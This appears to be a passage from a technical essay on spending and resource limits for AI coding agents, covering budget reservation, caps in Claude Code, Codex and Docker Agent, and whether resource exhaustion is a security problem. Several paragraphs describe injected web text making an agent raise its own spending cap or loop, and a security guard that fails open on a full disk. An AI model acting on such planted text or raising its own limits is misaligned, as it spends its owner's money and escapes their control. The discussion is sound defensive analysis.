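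All the safe designs with a cap of 60 did less work than the money allowed. Two calls would have cost only 46, but the second was refused because reserving money for both required 62. If the refused subagents had waited for the first refund, 37 would have been available, enough to reserve a second call. Equal shares were worse, because each subagent had 20 and needed to reserve 31, so none could make a call. A shared pool with a queue would probably waste less of the budget than refusing calls or dividing the money in advance.

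With several agents, Rust's compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it over. Khan tried three times to write such a program, and all three attempts failed to compile. In Python, the programmer has to remember to use the lock. Most of the agent software in Khan's catalogue uses Python, so it would need a rewrite to get this protection.

### The cost of reserving too much

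Khan's default method reserves roughly four to six times what calls cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5. A method that learns from earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider for an exact token count brought it close to 1, but took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

In a live test with a Rust toolkit called Rig, the software had 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents. It completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, an average of 0.18 cents each. It refused the other 18 because it was reserving about 1.04 cents per task, 5.6 times the actual cost, and only 0.96 cents remained. That amount could have paid for about five more tasks.

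Khan calculates that a business running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would set aside $3,000 a day. That overstates the burden, because the unused money returns after each call and the business would need all $3,000 at once only if the sessions all overlapped.

The gap between the reservation and the real cost could be larger for coding agents. At step 100 of the earlier example, a cautious program has to assume that the cache has expired, so it reserves $1.09 for input. If the model may write up to 32,000 tokens, the program adds $0.64 for output. The total, $1.73, is almost 30 times the cost of a normal call at that point, which is about $0.06. With a $5 budget, the run would stop once less than $1.73 remained. A lower limit on reply length would reduce the reservation, but it could cut off a long edit.

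Reasoning models make the estimate harder because they work through a problem in text that the user may not see. Providers charge for this hidden text, which Khan puts at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible reply, so a reservation based only on the visible reply can be far too low. Some providers let the user limit hidden reasoning, and OpenAI's `max_completion_tokens` setting was designed to cover hidden and visible tokens together. Where such a setting works, the software can still reserve a safe amount, but most of it will usually go unused. Khan found reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on reasoning-heavy tasks.

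Any limit also depends on accurate usage reports. In Khan's simulation of a provider that reported only half of each call's cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, and the average overshoot across all sessions was 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%. Checking against the real bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%. Bugs can make usage reports wrong, though deliberate under-reporting seems unlikely. Khan cites four reports of missing or wrong usage figures in one toolkit. A cancelled response may also never deliver its final token count.

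### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan propose giving every agent a "contract" that limits its tokens, calls, time and money and defines success. An agent that starts subagents divides its own budget among them, and their shares must not add up to more than the total. The main agent typically reserves 10–15% for unexpected needs, and whatever a subagent doesn't use returns to the shared budget. This adds a way to reuse leftover budget to the split design from Khan's test.

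In the main experiment, one agent wrote Python code for 70 programming problems and another tested it. Contracts limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, compared with six rounds and no token limit without contracts. With contracts, average token use fell by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%.

The token budget probably caused little of that saving, because the average run with a contract used only 7% of it. The lower number of rounds and the messages about the remaining budget are more likely causes. Token use without contracts also varied so much that a few very long runs must have made up much of the average.

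The drop in solved problems was five out of 70. It wasn't statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a real loss. Even so, tokens per solved problem fell from about 58,000 to 6,500, which would be a good trade for many users.

A second experiment covered 50 research tasks with three agents each. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule that shares must stay within the total. This rule limits only how much budget the main agent hands out, which is easy to guarantee by addition, so an agent could still exceed its share. One used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor received each call's token count only after the call returned.

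Khan compared Agent Contracts with the reservation software and a locked Python counter, using a 2-cent cap. All three allowed one call and refused the next. An earlier comparison with a lower cap is weak evidence. Both systems refused every call, which Khan defends by saying that a call would have cost six times the cap. But Khan lists the call at $0.0033 and the cap at $0.0054, so the call would have cost only 61% of the cap. Khan seems to have mixed up two units.

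### Limits in Claude Code, Codex and Docker Agent

| Limit | What happens at the limit | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, money per run | The run stops, and new subagents can't start | After estimated spending reaches the cap |
| Claude Code, turns per run | The run stops | At the chosen number of turns |
| Codex, tokens per run | Every agent in the run stops | After each agent's current response |
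| Docker Agent, money, tokens or time | The run stops | After the current turn |

According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, the option `--max-budget-usd` stops a Claude Code run when its estimated cost reaches a chosen amount. Spending by subagents counts towards the total, and Claude Code stops any still running in the background. Anthropic warns that spending can exceed the cap and that the estimate may differ from the bill.

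The spending cap works only in "print" mode, which scripts use for non-interactive runs. A user can't combine print mode with the option that starts a background session, so some of the sessions most likely to run unattended can't have this cap. The count also restarts each time a script resumes a session, so a script that resumes the same session ten times with a $5 cap can spend $50, plus any overshoot. The separate limit on turns also works only in print mode and has no default value.

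Codex gained a token limit for a whole run in June 2026. OpenAI's manual from earlier that month still described a loop that ends when the task is complete or the user cancels it. rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)*, defines the setting as a budget shared by all agents in a "rollout", meaning one run and all its subagents. Vaughan (2026) dates its release to version 0.142.0 and suggests that a team could use it as a daily ceiling. This suggestion is misleading because each new run would start with a new budget.

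Codex checks the budget after each response. *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, the change that added the stop, calls this "a soft boundary". An agent can finish its current response, then stops when Codex records the usage. The ceiling is therefore again almost B + k·m, measured in tokens.

According to rka-oai (2026), the budget counts output and uncached input but not cached reads. In the earlier 100-step example, only 218,000 of the 11.9 million input tokens would count. At the Opus 5.5 prices, the uncounted tokens make up $2.34 of the $3.43 input cost. The 400-step run has 3.75 times as much counted input as the 100-step run, but its cost is 11 times as high. OpenAI's prices differ, and compaction would limit the growth, but a Codex token budget is still a poor substitute for a spending limit.

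A shared token budget is still useful against an agent that keeps starting others, because all the agents draw on the same total and adding subagents doesn't raise it. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, describes a Codex mode in which the model may start subagents without an explicit request, and advises users not to turn it on without a budget.

*Budget*, part of Docker Agent's documentation, gives the same reason for its shared budgets. If every subagent had its own $5 allowance, a run could spend $50 by starting ten. Docker Agent can limit money, tokens and working time together, but has no budget by default. It can't count the cost of a model that it has no price for, so such a model could run indefinitely under a money limit alone. Docker Agent displays a warning in that case, and a token or time limit would still stop the run.

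### Account limits

A limit set on the provider's side doesn't depend on the agent program working correctly. Khan describes OpenAI's organisation limits and Anthropic's workspace limits as caps that software on the user's machine can't bypass. These limits cover everyone who shares the organisation or workspace, so a runaway agent could use up its owner's colleagues' allowance too. Giving unattended agents a separate workspace reduces this problem.

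Khan puts Google Cloud's billing budgets in the same group, but this is doubtful. Google Cloud budgets have traditionally only sent alerts, and owners have had to add a program that switches off billing in response. Budgets in Amazon's cloud service can both send alerts and automatically withdraw access to the models.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI sells credits to subscribers who have used up their allowance, and it charges per token for Codex runs that use an API key. The allowance acts as a hard limit only if an agent can't switch automatically to credits or an API key.

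Khan doesn't report how quickly any of the account limits take effect. The Codex user described earlier went about $212 over a $600 limit, which is 11 hours of spending at the average rate on the day with the $453 bill. The delay may have been shorter if the agents spent the money in a burst, or the limit may only have triggered a warning. An owner can test how a limit behaves by setting one of a few dollars on a separate workspace and making small calls until the provider refuses one.

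### Monitoring and lack of progress

A monitor should record the run, task and agent for each call, with separate token counts for cached reads, other input and output. The owner can then trace a high bill to its cause by comparing a task's cost with that of similar tasks and checking whether one subagent accounts for most of it.

Docker provides much of this for a single run. Its screen shows spending against each budget, turns amber and then red as a limit approaches, and can list costs by agent. When a run stops, the record gives the exact limit and amount, for example $0.0312 spent on a budget of $0.0300. Without that detail, an unattended script might treat the stopped run as finished or start it again.

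A stop rule can check for progress as well as spending, because spending alone doesn't show whether an agent is stuck. Signs of progress include a newly passing test, a changed file or a different error message. Suppose an agent normally spends 5 cents per step and the run has a $20 cap. A rule that stops the agent after 40 steps without progress limits a loop to about $2. With only the cap, the agent could spend the rest of the $20.

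Simple versions of this rule make obvious mistakes. An agent waiting for a ten-minute build may run the same status command every 30 seconds and get the same answer 20 times before the build succeeds. An agent can also edit a file back and forth without achieving anything, and a rule that looks only for changed files would count every edit as progress. Passing tests are better evidence, but some tasks don't have suitable tests, and difficult tasks can require a lot of reading before any result appears. The rule should probably pause the run and alert someone before ending it.

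Ye and Tan tested agents on 24 writing tasks about urgent crises. The agents stopped revising when their work reached a set quality score or after a set number of rounds. They used 23% fewer tokens than agents without these limits, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without the limits kept evaluating its work and never submitted anything. These results support telling an agent when its work is good enough, but they don't show how well a rule can recognise a stuck coding agent.

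### When a limit stops useful work

Stopping a useful run wastes less if the worktree and the conversation are still there, because the owner can raise the limit and continue. At step 100 of the earlier example, sending the context again after the cache has expired costs $1.09. Starting over costs another $3.43 and takes as long as the first attempt. If the run took place in a temporary container that disappears when the run stops, the owner may have to start over.

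Parallel runs can waste a shared budget even when none of them is stuck. Suppose two tasks each need $3.43 and share a $5 budget. If they run in parallel at the same speed, each stops after spending about $2.50 and neither finishes. If they run one after the other, the first finishes and the second stops after spending $1.57. Reserving money for each call doesn't prevent this waste, because it only guarantees that the budget covers the next call. A program that estimates the cost of a whole task before starting it can avoid some of these losses, although such estimates are unreliable.

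An agent also needs enough budget left to save its work. Codex sends a reminder each time another 10% of the budget is used, by default, and the owner can instruct the agent to commit its changes when little remains. Once the budget has run out, Codex also stops any later response, so the agent can't write a final summary. It is safest for the program that runs the agent to save the worktree whenever a limit takes effect, because this requires no model call and works even after the budget has run out.

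## Whether resource exhaustion counts as a security problem

Classifying resource exhaustion as a security problem affects who looks for missing limits, who reads the reports and who has to fix the faults. Many security policies leave it out, even though availability is one of security's three classic aims, alongside confidentiality and integrity. Availability means that authorized users can use a system when they need it.

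### Why access rules don't prevent denial of service

Early standards for secure computers concentrated on secrecy. The best known is the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), called the Orange Book. Its main requirements concerned who could read which data and how confident an evaluator could be that the system enforced those rules.

Yu and Gligor (1988) pointed out in *A Formal Specification and Verification Method* that a system could do all this well and still let one user starve the others. They cited UCLA Secure UNIX and Hydra, two operating systems whose designers kept the rules for sharing resources outside the trusted core. They wrote that few security practitioners at the time considered denial of service a security problem.

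An access rule allows or denies each request. Suppose two agents may both write to a 100 GB volume, and one fills it with logs. It has permission for every write, so it breaks no access rule, but the other agent can no longer save a file. Preventing this requires a limit on how much each agent may use, or on how long the others may have to wait.

Yu and Gligor define denial of service as one group of authorised users making a service unavailable to another group for longer than the intended and advertised wait. An intended wait of zero in effect gives each user a private service, while an infinite one guarantees users nothing. For any wait in between, the designer has to promise at least that it will end, and preferably when.

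This definition fits coding agents well. Its "users" are running programs that act for people, so an agent and its owner's text editor count as different users even on one laptop. It also doesn't mention intent, so a faulty build script can deny service just as an attacker can.

Drawing on earlier work by Gligor, the paper lists missing quotas, ways around quotas and poor handling of quota errors as the most common reasons why one user's access to a system comes to depend on what another user does. All three have appeared in coding agents or easily could. Claude Code's saved output had no maximum size, Cursor kept its caches where a limit on the project folder would not have covered them, and an agent may keep retrying a write after a disk-full error.

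Fair shares aren't always enough either. In an earlier example, two tasks split a budget evenly and neither finished. Yu and Gligor (1990), in *A specification and verification method for preventing denial of service*, argue that fair access proves little unless the designer also specifies when a user must get several resources at the same time and what rules users themselves must follow, such as giving a resource back after using it. They call these rules "user agreements".

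A service generally can't enforce such agreements from the inside. The closest equivalent for a coding agent is an instruction in the prompt, and the budget experiment by Nabi and colleagues showed how weak such an instruction is.

*A resource allocation model for denial of service* (Millen, 1992) assigns enforcement to a resource monitor, which is closely related to the trusted core that enforces secrecy. The monitor supports a promise about how long "benign" processes will wait. The promise can be that the wait will end, that it will end within a set time, or that it will end within a set time with a given probability, such as 99% within ten minutes.

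### Does the theory cover a large bill?

Yu and Gligor answer "unequivocally yes" to whether denial of service is a security problem, for two reasons. One is that it can leak information. If a system forbids two programs to communicate but has them share a disk quota, the first can fill the quota to signal a 1 or leave space free to signal a 0, and the second can read the message by trying to write. Adding quotas to a secure system can therefore open new leaks. Such leaks matter for classified systems, but hardly for a developer's laptop.

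They also argue, more generally, that security already deals with the controlled sharing of data and programs, which includes guaranteeing authorised users their access. I find this convincing for a shared disk, server or token allowance.

Yu and Gligor's definition of denial of service works less well for a metered account with no cap. The provider keeps answering everyone's requests, so nobody waits, and the harm is purely financial. The bill meets the definition only when it uses up a budget that other people or programs depend on. Denial of wallet therefore needs a different reason to count as a security problem, such as somebody spending the owner's money without permission.

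*Availability Policies*, a set of slides for a security textbook, treats having too few resources overall as a separate problem from denial of service. Uber's exhausted budget seems to be mostly a shortage of this kind.

### How security lists classify it

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software flaw, includes resource exhaustion as CWE-400, "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption". The entry covers any product that "does not properly control the allocation and maintenance of a limited resource". This definition doesn't require an attacker, and an output file with no maximum size fits it.

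CIRCL's page for CWE-400, *Uncontrolled Resource Consumption*, links 5,645 recorded vulnerabilities to the entry, so many people report such flaws as security problems. The entry is also labelled "Discouraged", which is advice about classifying individual bugs and doesn't mean that the flaw is harmless. People tend to pick CWE-400 for any bug that ends in heavy consumption, when a narrower entry would describe the mistake better.

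The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. The last entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, describes an application that lets users make excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, and it names denial of wallet. It also covers copying a model by querying it, which has little to do with resource exhaustion. All six of its example scenarios involve an attacker, and none involves a full disk.

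The entry rose to sixth place in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP. The focus moved from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where an attacker can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry now calls for spending caps and for circuit breakers that stop an agent. These measures would also stop an accidental loop, although the text is still about attackers.

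The higher rank is weak evidence about accidents, because three-quarters of the weight came from a vote among practitioners and only a quarter from recorded incidents. Those incidents came from public vulnerability databases, and OWASP could classify 6,639 of them. Someone whose agent looped all night is more likely to complain on a forum or a project's issue page, as the users described earlier did.

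OWASP (2025) also publishes a top ten for agents, with entries on dangers such as goal hijacking and rogue agents. None of its ten headings names resource exhaustion, though some are broad enough to include a runaway loop. The 2026 entry on unbounded consumption refers readers to the agent list.

The most direct advice for coding agents is one line in OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, which tells developers to limit the processor time, memory, disk space and number of processes available to an agent. The line is the last of six measures for isolating the agent, after advice on credentials and network access, so OWASP treats a disk limit as a security control, but not a prominent one.

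### Two threat models and an invented report

A threat model sets out which attackers, assets and harms a system's security is meant to cover. Apache Magpie (2026) has an unusually detailed one. Magpie is a set of instructions and tools that lets software maintainers use agents such as Claude Code for project work, including handling security reports.

Magpie's November 2026 threat model excludes denial of service against GitHub, mailing-list archives, vulnerability-record services and model APIs (the interfaces programs use to call a model). An appendix explains that Magpie can amplify an attack on such services but not start one, and that the services set their own rate limits. The appendix doesn't mention model APIs, so it's unclear why the maintainers added them to the exclusion. The exclusion covers making an API unavailable, which is different from running up the operator's bill.

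Magpie also does not guarantee any limit on the rate of incoming mail or of traffic from code-hosting sites. Its maintainers considered the risk that an attacker could flood a security mailing list to exhaust the agent's budget. They accepted that risk but would reconsider if someone reported such an incident.

The threat model includes rules for deciding what to do with a report, applied in a fixed order until one matches. Imagine that a Magpie mail tool saves a new copy of a large attachment every time the agent rereads one message. By morning, the maintainer's disk is full. The maintainer had followed the recommended security set-up and was using the read-only triage mode that the project suggests for unattended work. The rules would probably apply as follows, though Magpie's maintainers might read them differently:

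1. Known non-finding: the project's list of these is still empty.
2. Unsupported component: the project supports its mail tools.
3. Unsupported configuration: the maintainer used a supported one.
4. Faulty dependency: the fault is in Magpie's own tool.
5. Trusted input: mail counts as untrusted.
6. Excluded attacker: nobody attacked.
7. Disclaimed property: Magpie promises no cap on the size or rate of incoming content, but this attachment arrived only once.
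8. Broken promise: none of Magpie's 36 claimed properties concerns disk space.
9. No match: the report is a "model gap". It goes to the maintainers, who also have to revise the threat model.

The invented report therefore stays open, but small changes to the story would close it:

| What happened instead | Rule that matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's own output files filled the disk | Faulty dependency | Closed as outside the model |
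| A flood of mail filled the disk | Disclaimed property | Closed as intended behaviour |
| The maintainer had turned off confirmation prompts for a task that changes data | Unsupported configuration | Closed as outside the model |

The maintainer ends up with the same full disk in every case, but sending the report to the right place requires knowing which program wrote the files and why. Users often don't know this, as with the 442 GB cache folder.

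By contrast, the *Threat Model* for Missy, an agent that people run on their own Linux machines, has a heading for resource exhaustion and lists memory, disk, connections and API budget as targets. The protections include a spending cap per session, a 50 MB limit on each web response and a limit on context size.

None of the listed protections limits total disk use. If Missy saved every response, 2,000 of them at the maximum size would take up 100 GB. The developers also exclude from the threat model cases where other users or processes on the same machine fill the disk. A build that Missy starts is arguably such a process, so it isn't clear whether the threat model covers the most likely accident. Naming the disk as a target helps, but Missy's spending cap is more useful because it sets a limit.

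### Arguments for keeping it separate

Security work usually assumes an adversary, but an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust resources without one. The response is then different, because there is nobody to block and no stolen password to replace. However, security teams already plan for accidents when secrets are at stake. Magpie's threat model includes a "negligent insider" who means no harm but pastes confidential text into a public place, and its guard on shell commands treats "an injected instruction and an honest mistake" the same way. It would be odd to include accidental disclosure but exclude accidental exhaustion only because nobody intended it.

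Attacks and accidents are also hard to tell apart while they are happening. A monitor can detect that an agent has repeated the same call 200 times, but not whether a malicious web page or a bad test caused it. Stopping the agent is sensible in either case.

Another argument, that operators harm only themselves, is fair for a developer with a personal laptop and account, who has every reason to fix the problem, but it fails when people share resources. Suppose ten developers share a budget of $1,000 a week, and one leaves an agent in the loop described earlier, which costs $18 an hour. If the loop starts at six on Friday evening with the full budget available, the money runs out before two on Monday morning, and the other nine can't use their agents when they arrive at work.

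Damage from resource exhaustion is often easier to undo than damage from a leak, since a user can delete a cache but can't make a published password secret again. Yu and Gligor's definition allows for this, because a designer can include recovery time in the advertised wait. If a team promises disk space within an hour and clears a full disk in ten minutes, it has kept its promise. But money spent and work that an agent couldn't save may be gone for good. I think reversibility justifies rating most cases of exhaustion as less severe, but not refusing to count any of them as security problems.

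The most practical argument against counting resource exhaustion as a security problem is that reviewers who accepted every such report would have little time for anything else. Nearly every program uses too much of some resource if its input is large enough. The security FAQ for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, has long treated denial of service as a stability or abuse issue rather than a vulnerability. Anthropic's security-review tool for code, released in 2025, filters out findings about denial of service, rate limits and exhausted memory by default. Bug bounty programmes often forbid denial-of-service testing too, though mainly because a successful test would disrupt the live service.

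A published limit would make many of these reports easier to judge. Without one, a report that the agent used a lot of disk space leads to an argument about how much is too much. If the developers promise that a run will never write more than 20 GB, a report that one wrote 45 GB can be checked against that limit. Under Magpie's rules, reports of other harms are already valid only if they show a broken promise. Developers who aren't ready to promise a limit can reasonably argue that such reports belong in the ordinary bug tracker.

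Finally, operations staff usually manage disks and finance staff manage budgets. They know better than a security team how much a project should use. An older paper by Leiwo, Aura and Nikander, *Towards Network Denial of Service Resistant Protocols*, similarly notes in discussing European evaluation criteria that technical security measures protect availability only in part, and that managerial measures are also needed.

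Choosing a spending cap and protecting it are separate jobs, though. If the agent can edit the settings file that holds the cap, instructions planted in a page it reads can make it raise the cap. Keeping the cap out of the agent's reach is ordinary security work, whoever chose the amount. Finance staff are also unlikely to ask whether a subagent or a resumed session starts with a fresh budget.

### An accidental loop, a hostile page and a stopped log

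A Codex session repeated the same plan for nine hours and used up a user's weekly allowance. No attacker was involved, the loss fell on the user, and the allowance came back the following week. Most of the arguments for treating resource exhaustion separately from security apply here, and an ordinary bug report seems right. The security team should be involved if the allowance belongs to a whole department, or if an outsider could trigger the same loop on purpose.

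If hidden text on a web page makes an agent repeat a pointless check, that is a security problem by almost any definition, even though the bill may be the same as for an accidental loop. One fix may not be enough, as it would be for the accident, because the attacker can adapt the text and try again. Even with a $5 cap per run, the owner loses about $150 if a scheduled agent reads the page every night for a month, so besides the cap, the owner needs someone to find the page and block it.

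The older theory does not quite fit the hostile page. Meadows's *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service* argues against relying on access rules because network attackers can tie up a server before it has checked who they are. The author of a web page never has to identify themselves to the victim's system, because the agent, an authorised user, consumes the resources for them. A limit on the agent therefore works even when nobody can identify the attacker.

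It is unclear how Magpie's rules apply to this case. Its threat model includes an agent influenced by outside text as an adversary, but none of its promises concerns spending. A reviewer could close the report under the exclusion for model APIs, although the API never became unavailable. Under a strict reading of the rules, the report would be another model gap.

A full disk that stops security logging is the most serious of these cases, even if it starts as an accident. Missy's developers rely on an audit trail to investigate prompt injection and malicious tool servers. If a build cache fills the disk that holds the trail, later actions may leave no record, and deleting the cache won't recover the missing entries. An attacker could also fill the disk deliberately before acting. Missy's threat model partly excludes resource exhaustion, but resource exhaustion can disable the audit trail that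 the rest of the model depends on.

The effect of a failed write depends on how the software handles it. Linux's audit service lets an administrator choose from options that range from continuing without records, which loses evidence, to shutting down the machine, which turns a full disk into a complete outage. Security checks can also be designed to either allow or block an action when they fail. Magpie's guard on shell commands lets a command through if the guard itself fails, while its tool for approved operations refuses. If a full disk caused the guard to fail, commands would run without the security check. Magpie's documentation doesn't mention this possibility, which would be easy to test.

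The usual remedy is to give the logs their own section of the disk. Dividing a disk this way can waste space. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein (unrelated to the worktree tool of the same name) gives the example of reserving 10 MB of mail space for every user when the average user has less than 1 MB of mail, which leaves over 90% of the reserved space empty. Reserving space for security logs wastes much less, since 5 GB is only 1% of a 500 GB disk. The reserved section can still fill up if an agent performs enough logged actions, so it needs its own alert.

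### Leaving a problem out of bug reports

A security team can decline to treat a filled disk as a vulnerability and still expect somebody to prevent it. Prevention gets neglected when everyone assumes that a problem excluded from security is nobody's job. Chromium's policy avoids this because a denial-of-service bug can still go to developers who work on crashes and stability, but a developer running an agent on a laptop may have no such colleagues.

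Magpie's maintainers handle the mailing-list flood well by describing the threat, saying that whoever runs the list should moderate it, and naming the event that would make them reconsider. They do much less about disk use and model spending. The threat model gives operators eight responsibilities, including some for confirmation prompts, credentials and access to private trackers, but none for setting a disk quota or a spending cap. A general reference to "host hardening" may include quotas, but the threat model doesn't specify this.

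A better exclusion would say who is responsible for the problem. For the team with the 100 GB volume described earlier, it could read: "We don't accept security reports about agents filling their own volume. The server team sets the quotas and receives an alert at 80 GB. Please report any way for an agent to write outside the volume, change its quota or stop the audit log."
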